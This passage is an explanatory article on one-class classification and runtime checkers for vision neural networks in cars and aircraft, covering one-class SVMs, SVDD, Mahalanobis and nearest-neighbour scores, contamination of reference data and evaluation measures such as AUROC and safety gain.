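# One-class classification for checking neural networks in safety-critical vision

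## What a one-class checker does

A one-class checker is a small detector that engineers attach to a vision network, a neural network that finds, for example, pedestrians in a car's camera image or a runway in an aircraft's. They fit the checker only on examples known to be good. It then compares each new image, or the numbers the network computes from it, with those examples and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The rest of the system can respond by braking, handing over to a human or falling back on another sensor. The alarm matters most where a wrong prediction can hurt people. Many researchers call the checker a "monitor" or "supervisor".

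An ordinary classifier chooses between classes and needs examples of each. One-class classification, which gives one-class checkers their name, is for problems in which one class has plenty of examples and the other has none, or too few to represent it (Khan and Madden, 2013, *One-Class Classification*). Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, place most recent checkers for neural networks in this family because their designers have no examples of unsafe inputs and so fit the checker to the network's training data.

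### From pixels to a prediction

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, which a neural network passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum. One popular rule, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. The results are called the layer's activations, and they become the input to the next layer. Activations in early layers tend to reflect edges and textures, while those in later layers tend to reflect whole objects.

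*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that locates the four corners of a runway. The network divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches. The last layer before the prediction outputs a list of 384 numbers for each patch. Such a list, the output of a chosen layer for a given input, is called a feature vector. Engineers can use each patch's vector separately or average the vectors into one for the whole image. Valentin and colleagues use a weighted average. The network's final step reduces the patch vectors to eight numbers, two coordinates for each corner.

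A classification network ends differently, with one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and car become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the largest of these is the softmax confidence. But logits of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A high confidence therefore means that one class scored well above the others, not that the input fits any of them. Khan and Madden give the example of a fruit and vegetable classifier, which would label a cat as one or the other.

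### Where the checker attaches

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort checkers by whether their numbers come from the input, a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) or the output. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists much the same three places in its machine learning guidance.

A checker at the input can stop a bad image before the network processes it, and engineers can build it without touching the network. But Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that two networks trained on the same data may come to rely on different features, so a checker that uses no information from the network has little basis for predicting that network's mistakes. Hidden layers carry more information about how the network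 has processed the image, but they produce many numbers, and engineers must choose which layer to use. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidelines for that choice. The output is the simplest place to attach a checker, since it may hold only a handful of numbers, but networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, which can mislead a checker that relies on the output.

### Four steps, from reference data to alarm

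Engineers first collect known-good examples as reference data, usually all or part of the network's training set. If this data contains unnoticed bad examples, the checker's boundary expands to include them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem contamination.

Developers then fit a description of the reference data. One of the simplest descriptions is a single point, the average of the feature vectors of all the reference images. The distance from a new image's feature vector to this average is the anomaly score, a number that grows as an input looks less like the reference data. Other checkers draw a closed boundary around the data, as the one-class support vector machine does, or store the range of values that each activation takes.

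An autoencoder describes the data in another way. It is a network in two halves. The encoder compresses an image x into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an image x̂ from that list. The reconstruction error is the squared difference between original and copy, summed over all pixels:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

If three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and their copies have 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the error is 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Training adjusts both halves of the autoencoder to make the average error over the reference images as small as possible. Ruff and colleagues note that without some restriction like the short list in the middle, the best solution would be to copy every input unchanged, and the error would be zero for good and bad images alike. The short list has room only for the regularities of the reference data, so the autoencoder should rebuild good images well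 and strange ones badly. The reconstruction error can therefore serve as the anomaly score, although some strange images are still rebuilt well.

The third step is to set the threshold, the anomaly score above which the checker raises an alarm. Engineers can score a batch of good images, preferably ones they didn't use for fitting, and put the threshold where 95% of the scores fall below it. This fixes the false alarm rate, the share of good inputs that the checker rejects, at about 5%. The number of bad inputs the checker will accept remains unknown, and Khan and Madden explain that estimating it requires at least some bad examples. Ruff and colleagues advise a stricter threshold where a missed anomaly would have serious consequences, and a looser one where there is so much data that false alarms would overwhelm the people who handle them.

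At run time the checker scores each new input and accepts or rejects it. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tested this with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. An actor lay down in the car's path. The training data contained pedestrians but none lying on the ground, and the camera checker flagged the actor as an anomaly. The car made an emergency stop and recorded the scene. After the team retrained the system on the recording, the network recognised the lying pedestrian and the same scene raised no alarm. The demonstration was staged and produced no error rates, and the team has yet to test the planned switch to a simpler perception system without machine learning.

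### Why engineers use good data alone

It is easy to stage a scene with one pedestrian lying down, but not every scene that might mislead a network. Serious failures are so rare that, by an estimate Aslam and colleagues cite, validating an automated highway system would take 6.62 billion kilometres of driving. Waiting for failures or causing them can also do serious harm. In Khan and Madden's example, a factory machine's normal operation is easy and cheap to measure, but collecting examples of its faults would mean breakdowns and perhaps injuries. Even a large collection of failures has gaps. As Ruff and colleagues observe, anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, so known anomalies seldom represent future ones.

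Engineers use bad examples when they are easy to produce. Valentin and colleagues cropped landing images so that the runway corners fell outside the frame, and trained a detector on images with and without a runway. That detector is not a one-class checker, because it was trained on examples of one particular kind of failure. The only failures in its test were of the same kind.

### Four meanings of "good"

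Fitting on good data requires a definition of a good image. The literature contains at least four and often mixes them.

An image may be good because it comes from the training distribution, meaning the same source and conditions as the training data. The boundary of that distribution is vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy on them fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Which step took the photographs out of the training distribution is a matter of convention.

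Or an image may be good because it lies inside the operating domain, the conditions under which engineers have specified that the system should work. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) specified such a domain for a runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The runway had to have distinctive markings and be fully visible in clear daylight, and the aircraft had to be inside a cone of permitted approach positions and angles. They then checked the positions and angles in a public training set made for this task, and only 7,868 of its 12,212 images lay inside the cone. They removed the other 4,344 before training, because a network trained on them would have made them good in the first sense even though they were outside its operating domain.

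A third meaning is that nobody has altered the image, or the scene in front of the camera, to make the network make a mistake. This depends on intent, and an altered image can look entirely normal to a person.

The last meaning is that the network handles the image correctly. Unlike the others, this meaning depends on the network, since different networks make different mistakes. It can also exclude training data. Guérin and colleagues worked with a network that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images belong to the training distribution, but they are poor examples of what the network can do, so Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the reference data. Dario and colleagues followed this advice and fitted one of their checkers only on the logits of correct detections.

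The fourth meaning is the one that matters to a passenger. The others are proxies for it, and later experiments showed that unfamiliarity and error can be only loosely connected.

### What the checker has to catch

Because "good" can mean different things, a checker has three kinds of problem to detect. An unfamiliar input, also called out-of-distribution, differs from the training data in its content or viewing conditions. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no class for dogs and so cannot classify it correctly. A manipulated input is one that someone has altered on purpose to make the network err. Ferreira and colleagues also describe black lines painted on the asphalt so that the network mistakes them for a lane. An in-distribution error is a wrong prediction on an input that resembles the training data, such as failing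 to detect a pedestrian on a crossing in plain daylight when the training set contains thousands of similar examples.

These cases place different demands on a checker. The dog differs from the reference data, but the missed pedestrian does not, so a checker at the input cannot detect this error, and any sign of it must be in the network's own activations or output. The painted lines involve an attacker. An adaptive attacker, one who knows that the checker exists, can keep changing the lines until both the network and the checker fail. Dario and colleagues count manipulated images among the in-distribution errors because the alteration can be imperceptible. Schotschneider and colleagues list them separately, which is more useful for anyone who has to plan for an attacker.

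### Measuring a checker

Suppose that a checker scores 1,000 road images, of which the network handles 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. The counts are invented.

| Anomaly score | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 600 | 10 |
| 1 to 2 | 255 | 30 |
| 2 to 3 | 36 | 30 |
| above 3 | 9 | 30 |
| All images | 900 | 100 |

With the threshold at 2, the checker rejects 45 of the 900 good images, a false alarm rate of 5%, and accepts 40 of the 100 errors, or 40%. Because this threshold accepts 95% of the good images, that 40% is also the checker's FPR95, the share of anomalies accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of good inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where a positive is an input accepted as good. Dario and colleagues instead use "false positive" for a correct prediction that the checker rejects, so readers have to check which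 convention a paper follows.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random good input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An error in the top band of the table scores higher than the 891 good images in the lower bands and can be treated as tied with the nine in its own band. If each tie counts as half, that error's total is 895.5. Adding up the totals for all 100 errors and dividing by the 90,000 possible pairs gives 0.87, which looks respectable even though the checker let 40 of those errors through.

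Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that relate more directly to what happens to the vehicle. In the simple form that Dario and colleagues use, each is a share of all inputs. Safety gain is the share on which the checker catches an error, here 60 in 1,000 or 0.06. Residual hazard is the share on which it misses an error, 0.04. Availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct prediction, 0.045. The first two always add up to the network's error rate without a checker, here 0.10. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises the safety gain to 0.09 and cuts the residual hazard to 0.01, but it also raises the availability cost to 0.30, so the car would disregard nearly a third of its camera images even though the network's predictions on them were correct.

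The simple form treats all errors alike, but the original definitions weigh them by their consequences. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement, for example, counts for less than missing one on the road. In these definitions, safety gain is the change in the system's expected safety from adding the checker, residual hazard is the remaining gap in expected safety between the system with the checker and one with a perfect network, and availability cost is the mission progress the system loses because of the checker. Safety gain can be negative if needless rejections cause dangerous manoeuvres.

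All these figures depend on which images are counted in the right-hand column. Many papers use images from an unrelated collection, whether or not the network errs on them, so their AUROC does not measure how well a checker finds errors. Dario and colleagues counted actual errors. Their network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic landing images. The checker on its logits had a safety gain of 0.040, a residual hazard of 0.162 and an availability cost of 0.066, so it rejected more correct predictions than wrong ones.

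## Drawing a boundary around normal data, 1990s to 2004

In the early 1990s, companies that wanted to use neural networks struggled to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Christopher Bishop, a computer scientist at Aston University in England, said that an important source of errors was novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data. His paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) gave a way to measure how novel an input is and examined how novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output. He demonstrated the method on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil along with substances such as water and gas.

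Many people at the time thought neural networks unfit for safety-critical systems. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, replied that engineers should treat them as statistical tools, whose outputs have a definite meaning. A well-trained classifier approximates the probability of a class C given an input x, and Bayes' theorem breaks that probability down:

P(C | x) = p(x | C) P(C) / p(x)

Here p(x | C) is the density of class C around x, or how closely its examples cluster there. P(C) is how common the class is, and p(x) is the density of all inputs around x, whatever their class. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that their densities at some strange input are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹. The formula gives the first class a probability of 99%, although neither class ever produces anything much like this input. Because the formula divides by p(x), the result doesn't show how small p(x) is.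 Bishop also described a simpler safeguard, rejecting any input whose largest class probability is low. This works where two classes overlap, but it would accept this input at 99%. A novelty detector addresses this problem by estimating p(x) or another quantity that serves the same purpose.

### Learning from healthy cases

Doctors and engineers modelled normal data for the more practical reason that they had little else. In the mid-1990s British screening produced three million mammograms a year, but the databases available to researchers contained very few abnormal ones. Tarassenko, Hayton and colleagues (1995) explained in *Novelty detection for the identification of masses in mammograms* that a classifier trained in the standard way, to minimise its average squared error, would ignore such a rare class. They instead modelled normality using the many mammograms without masses, then searched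 new images for regions that did not fit the model.

Bishop had another remedy for the same imbalance. Engineers can train the network on a higher share of tumour images than occurs in practice, then correct its outputs. They divide each class probability by the class's share of the training set, multiply it by the real share, and rescale the results to sum to 1. If half the training images show tumours but only 1 in 100 patients has one, an output of 90% for "tumour" becomes about 8%. This keeps the advantages of an ordinary classifier, but it requires enough tumour images to learn from and doesn't help with abnormalities missing from the collection.

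Novelty detection spread to other fields in which failures were rare. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) modelled normal medical signals as a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, and used the model to detect epileptic seizures. Researchers at Oxford looked for unusual vibrations in jet engines, and others monitored helicopter gearboxes.

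### Closed boundaries and a name

Meanwhile, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States were trying to recognise military targets. Moya reported in *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification* that a simple linear network trained on views of vehicles taken every 10 degrees could recognise the vehicles from new angles, but could not tell them from everything else. A linear network compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a limit, so it accepts everything on one side of a straight boundary, including inputs arbitrarily far from any vehicle. Moya found that a network with second-order inputs did better. These inputs include products of pairs of input values, which allow the boundary to curve round and close.

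Moya and colleagues applied the same reasoning to radar images in *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications* (1993). They argued that many neural networks fail at the task because their boundaries are open, and compared three types of network that might avoid this. The best one, ART-2A, recognised new views of known targets, distinguished between the targets and rejected non-targets, all with 100% success. But its performance was sensitive to a setting called vigilance and to the number of passes through the training set.

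Moya and Hush (1996), in *Network Constraints and Multiobjective Optimization for One-Class Classification*, designed a network whose boundaries are always closed ellipsoids, which are stretched spheres that can point in any direction. Training balances classifying the reference data correctly against keeping the ellipsoids small. Without the second aim, a boundary around every possible input would count as perfect. The network needed no examples from outside the class. Moya and Hush tested it on a classic set of flower measurements.

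The term "one-class classification" is older than this paper, which people often credit with it. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) traces the concept to a 1975 paper by Minter on "single-class classification" and the words "one-class classifier" to a 1989 conference paper by Hush.

In ordinary classification, examples on both sides help determine where the boundary goes. Tax and Duin (2001) point out that one-class classification has examples only from inside the boundary, so it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction. Preferring the smallest region also implicitly assumes something about where anomalies lie, and researchers examined that assumption closely only after 2018. Around 2000, two groups turned the preference for the smallest region into optimisation problems that a computer can solve exactly.

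### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, adapted the support vector machine, a popular classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Having only one class, they separated it from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. Separating raw data from the origin would be arbitrary, so the method first transforms each input x, which can be an image or a feature vector, into a much longer list of numbers, Φ(x).

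The computer never has to write out that list. It needs only the dot product of two transformed inputs, which a function called a kernel supplies directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

The kernel is 1 when two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls. Since k(x, x) = 1, every transformed input lies at distance 1 from the origin, and since the kernel is always positive, any two are less than a right angle apart. The data therefore lies on one part of a sphere, and a plane can separate that part from the origin.

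For n reference points, the method finds the plane by solving this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The vector w sets the plane's direction and ρ its offset, so the plane lies at distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. The first two terms push the plane outwards, towards the data, which leaves less room on the accepted side. Each slack variable ξᵢ is zero if point i lies on the accepted side and otherwise measures how far the point falls short. The constant ν, the Greek letter nu, sets the penalty on slack, and a small ν penalizes leaving points out more heavily.

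To solve the problem, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each point's first constraint and βᵢ ≥ 0 to its second, and subtract the constraints from the objective:

L = ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − Σ αᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) − ρ + ξᵢ) − Σ βᵢξᵢ

At the solution the derivatives of L with respect to w, ρ and each ξᵢ are zero. This gives three conditions:

w = Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ)

Σ αᵢ = 1

αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νn)

So w is a weighted average of the transformed reference points. The weights add up to 1, and because βᵢ cannot be negative, no weight can exceed 1/(νn). Putting these conditions back into L leaves a problem in the weights alone:

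minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1

Φ has disappeared, and only kernel values remain. The finished checker accepts a new input x if

Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

The left side is a weighted measure of how similar x is to the reference data. Subtracting it from ρ gives an anomaly score with a threshold of zero. ρ equals the value of the left side at any reference point that lies exactly on the boundary. Points strictly inside the boundary have a weight of zero, so the checker only needs to store the others, which are called support vectors.

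In a small example, the reference data are two points on a line, at 0 and 1, and γ = 1. By symmetry, each point has a weight of ½. The weighted similarity at either point is ½(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.684, so this is the threshold ρ. The midpoint scores 0.779 and passes, while a new input at 2 scores 0.193 and fails. The accepted region is exactly the interval from 0 to 1. If γ is 10 instead, ρ drops to 0.500, but the midpoint's similarity drops to 0.082. The accepted region splits into two small parts, one around each reference point, and everything between them is rejected. A large γ therefore fits the boundary too closely to the reference points, while a small one smooths over real gaps in the data. Good examples alone are not enough to determine the right value.

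### What nu controls

The parameter ν has a direct meaning, which made the method easier to use than one with an arbitrary penalty. With 1,000 reference points and ν = 0.01, νn is 10 and no weight can exceed 0.1.

A reference point outside the boundary has positive slack. Its βᵢ must then be zero, because at the solution a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint is tight, so the point's weight is the full 0.1. The weights add up to 1, so at most ten points can be outside. Since no weight can exceed 0.1, there must also be at least ten support vectors. If only four points are outside, they account for 0.4, and at least six more on the boundary must share the remaining 0.6. In general, ν is an upper limit on the fraction of reference points outside the boundary and a lower limit on the fraction that are support vectors.

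With ν = 0.01, the false alarm rate on new images can differ from 1%. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, both fractions approach ν as the reference data grows, but this limit applies to the points used for fitting, and the boundary lies close to those points. In the two-point case, a new input at −0.1 scores 0.644 and fails, though it is barely outside the data. Engineers therefore still have to measure the false alarm rate on good images that they kept out of the fitting. Even 1,000 such images give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 1%, they will usually produce between about 4 and 16 false alarms.

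### The smallest enclosing sphere

David Tax and Robert Duin, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, started from a more intuitive picture. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, drew the smallest sphere that contains the reference data and called the method support vector domain description, or SVDD. They soon changed "domain" to "data". Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, described a form that tolerates some outliers in the reference data. With a centre a and a radius R, the problem is:

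minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The constant C is the price of leaving a point outside. The same steps as before show that the centre is a weighted average of the transformed reference points, a = Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ), with weights that add up to 1 and never exceed C. The remaining problem is:

maximise Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A new input passes if its squared distance from the centre is at most R². That distance, too, needs only kernel values:

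‖Φ(x) − a‖² = k(x, x) − 2 Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

With a Gaussian kernel, k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is always 1, so the first sum in the maximisation is the constant Σ αᵢ = 1. This leaves only the double sum to minimise, which is the problem that Schölkopf and colleagues solve. If C = 1/(νn), both methods give the same weights and accept the same regions. The regions match because the transformed inputs all lie on a sphere around the origin, and a plane and a second sphere can cut the same cap off it.

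The two methods are equivalent for any kernel in which k(x, x) is the same for every input, but they differ when the data are not transformed. For example, if the reference data cluster around the point (5, 5), the plane is a straight line between the cluster and the origin. The plane method accepts the point (100, 100) because it is on the same side of the line as the cluster, while the sphere method rejects it because it is outside the sphere. Tax and Duin's sphere method can also use known anomalies, by requiring the sphere to exclude them, but it is then no longer a pure one-class method.

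Both methods are still in use. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) attributes their appeal to learning an explicit boundary without strong assumptions about how the data is distributed. Hayashi and colleagues list variants that run faster or handle noise better. Deep SVDD later replaced the fixed kernel with a trained network.

### Distance that takes correlation into account

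An older approach makes a strong assumption and gets a very simple checker in return. It treats the reference data as one Gaussian cloud, described by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

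Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the spread of good data in that direction, so a deviation of the same size counts more where good data varies less.

Suppose that a checker uses two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The covariance matrix has 1 in both diagonal places and 0.9 in the other two. Its determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and inverting it gives

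D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the centre in ordinary distance. For (2, 2), D² is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2. For (2, −2), it is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. If the data is Gaussian, 99% of good points have a D² below 9.21, which is −2 ln 0.01. With 9.21 as the threshold, the checker accepts the first point and rejects the second.

Simpler checks would miss the second point, (2, −2). Each of its features is two standard deviations from the mean, so a checker that looks at one feature at a time would not flag it. A circle wide enough to hold 99% of good points would have a radius of about 3.6 and would include both points. The second point is unusual because of how its features combine. Good data has a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal on which the features agree, and only 0.1 along the other. The squared ordinary distance is 8 for both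 points, and dividing it by these variances gives 4.2 for the first point and 80 for the second, as before.

A weakness of this method is that it assumes the normal data form a single cloud. If one feature is near −5 in daytime images and near 5 at night, with a variance of 1 around each value, its overall mean is 0 and its variance is 26. A typical day or night image then has a D² of 25/26, or 0.96, while an image with the value 0, unlike anything in the reference data, has a perfect score of 0. A mixture of Gaussians such as Roberts and Tarassenko's avoids this by giving each cluster its own centre. High dimensions are another difficulty. For a feature vector of 384 numbers, the size used in the runway network described earlier, the covariance matrix has 73,920 distinct entries and cannot be inverted unless there are more than 384 reference vectors.

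### Asking the nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour method doesn't assume that the normal data has a particular shape. It stores all the reference data and scores a new input by its distance to the closest stored point, or to the k-th closest. In the day-and-night case, an image at 0 is far from both clusters, so it correctly gets a high score.

A single threshold on that distance works poorly if some parts of the data are dense and others sparse. A distance of 1 might be normal between images of rare weather but unusually large between images of an empty motorway. The local outlier factor, introduced in 2000, instead compares the density around a new input with the density around its neighbours, and raises the score only if the input is more isolated than they are.

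A plain search through 50,000 stored reference vectors of 384 numbers each takes about 19 million multiplications per input. The Mahalanobis distance takes about 148,000, regardless of the amount of reference data. A one-class support vector machine compares the input only with its support vectors, so its count falls between these two and can be close to the lower one. With ν = 0.01, it has at least 500 support vectors and needs at least 192,000 multiplications.

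### Bad points in the reference data

A few blurred, mislabelled or corrupted images usually get into the reference data, and the methods differ in how much damage this contamination does.

The Mahalanobis distance is the most fragile, because every point affects the mean and the covariance, and distant points affect them most. If one of the 1,000 reference points in the two-feature example is a corrupted record at (100, −100), the variance along the narrow diagonal rises from 0.1 to about 20. The D² of (2, −2) then falls from 80 to 0.36, so the checker accepts it. The corrupted record is easy to find, because its own D² is 994.

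A cluster of milder bad points can go undetected. If a fraction p of the reference data sits at (2, −2) and the rest is good, the D² of that point is 8(1 − p)/(0.1 + 8p). With 10 bad points in 1,000 it is 44, and with 50 it is 15.2. With 87 it falls below the 9.21 limit, so the checker accepts the points that corrupted it. Scoring the reference data and deleting the worst cases no longer works, because the bad points do not stand out.

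The minimum covariance determinant, a remedy from statistics, searches for the most compact subset of the reference data, usually at least half of it, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. This would exclude both the corrupted record and the cluster of 87. But in simulations from 1996, Rocke and Woodruff found outliers very hard to detect when they made up 35% of the data and almost impossible at 40%.

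The sphere without slack is as sensitive to outliers as the Mahalanobis distance. If 999 good points are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1 and a bad one lies at 9, the smallest interval that contains them all has its centre at 4 and a radius of 5, so it accepts an input at 8. Its centre is the average of the two extreme points, each with a weight of ½. Setting C = 0.1 limits each point's weight to a tenth, which keeps the centre within 0.01 of zero and the radius just under 1. The resulting interval excludes eight good points along with the bad one.

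This protection works only when the bad points are few. With ν = 0.01 and 1,000 reference points, at most ten can fall outside the boundary. If 50 are bad, the boundary must enclose at least 40 of them. Engineers who suspect 5% contamination can raise ν to 0.05, but that allows the boundary to exclude more good data, and the points outside may not be the bad ones. A tight cluster of bad images may fall inside the boundary while scattered good images fall outside.

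With nearest neighbours, a bad training image makes the checker accept new inputs close to it but has no effect elsewhere. Using the distance to the fifth-closest training image instead of the closest removes even that effect for an isolated bad image, because there are no similar images near it. Images from a vehicle are seldom isolated, though. A camera with a smeared lens records hundreds of nearly identical bad frames in a minute, so each has far more than five close neighbours.

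## Fitting checkers to a network's own layers, 2016 to 2022

By the mid-2010s neural networks could label photographs almost as well as people, but it had also become easy to show how badly they handled unfamiliar images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that would fool a network, using simulated evolution in some searches and the network's own gradients in others. They found patterns that no person could recognise but that leading networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence, such as a kind of static labelled "lion".

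Finding meaningless inputs that a network classifies with high confidence doesn't require a search. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and its softmax confidence averaged 91%. They attributed this to the exponential function in softmax, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability.

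### Confidence as an anomaly score

Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector out of this misleading number anyway. Its anomaly score is

s(x) = 1 − max P(c | x)

where the maximum runs over all classes c. Engineers have only the threshold to set, and good images are enough for that.

The score can work because it only has to rank images. Noise scored 91% on average, but real digits usually scored higher, and the AUROC for separating them was 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. With pictures of scenes as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.95 and 0.91. Their weakest image result was 0.85, for digits against letters in various typefaces. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes from this, contrary to Bishop's advice, that a detector does not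 necessarily need a model of p(x).

The baseline also detects some errors on in-distribution inputs. The AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones was 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. The wrong predictions on MNIST still had an average confidence of 86%, so confidence is useful only for comparing predictions with one another.

### Supervisors for driving networks

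The car industry had a practical interest in such detectors. In January 2019, the specification ISO/PAS 21448 addressed hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, proposed guarding driving networks with a "supervisor" that hands over to simpler software without machine learning when an input does not resemble the training data. They criticized most designers for testing their supervisors on a single scenario with a single measure of their choosing, and proposed six test cases and seven measures instead.

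One of the measures is the share of inputs that a supervisor can accept while keeping the network as accurate as it was on good images alone. Henriksson and colleagues mixed 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 with 10,000 from Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. They used the softmax score to guard VGG16, a plain 16-layer network that classified 91.9% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The AUROC was a respectable 0.857, but the supervisor could accept only 23% of the mixture, or about 4,500 images, so it rejected more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. This low share is partly due to the test, because Tiny ImageNet also contains animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10.

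A variational autoencoder, a probabilistic form of the autoencoder, did far better on simulated driving. Henriksson and colleagues trained it on sunny motorway scenes, and it separated them perfectly from foggy motorways and from city streets. Both cases were easy, because the fog was an overlay on the same test images and a city street looks very different from a motorway.

The group then studied how a supervisor's performance changes as its network learns. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) saved copies of two networks after every tenth pass through the training data and tested supervisors on each copy. The AUROC rose almost in a straight line with the network's accuracy. In the most accurate copies, however, more anomalies got through even when the threshold was strict enough to reject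 95% of good images. These were the anomalies the network was most confident about. They blamed the misses on overfitting, in which a network learns its training images too closely, and on the overlap between the two collections.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) found the relationship less consistent in an extended study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, which compared three supervisors on four networks. Among copies whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. Poor settings cannot fully explain this, because the softmax score has no settings and varied too. On random noise, the same score reached an AUROC of 0.99 with one network and 0.33, worse than chance, with VGG16. A team that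 retrains its network therefore has to test the checker again, even if the accuracy has not changed.

### One Gaussian per class

Softmax discards information that the hidden layers still contain. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, recovered some of it with the Mahalanobis distance. They started with the feature vector f(x) from the last hidden layer. For each class c they computed the mean μ_c of the training images' vectors, and for all classes together a single covariance matrix Σ of the deviations from those means. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class:

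s(x) = min (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

with the minimum over all classes. Separate means avoid the weakness of a single cloud. The shared matrix is a compromise. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that there are usually too few examples to estimate one matrix per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each class, and Lee and colleagues' network produced vectors of 512 numbers, so a matrix fitted to one class could not even be inverted.

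Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussians by a link with softmax. Write f for f(x) and expand the logarithm of a Gaussian density, leaving out constants:

−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

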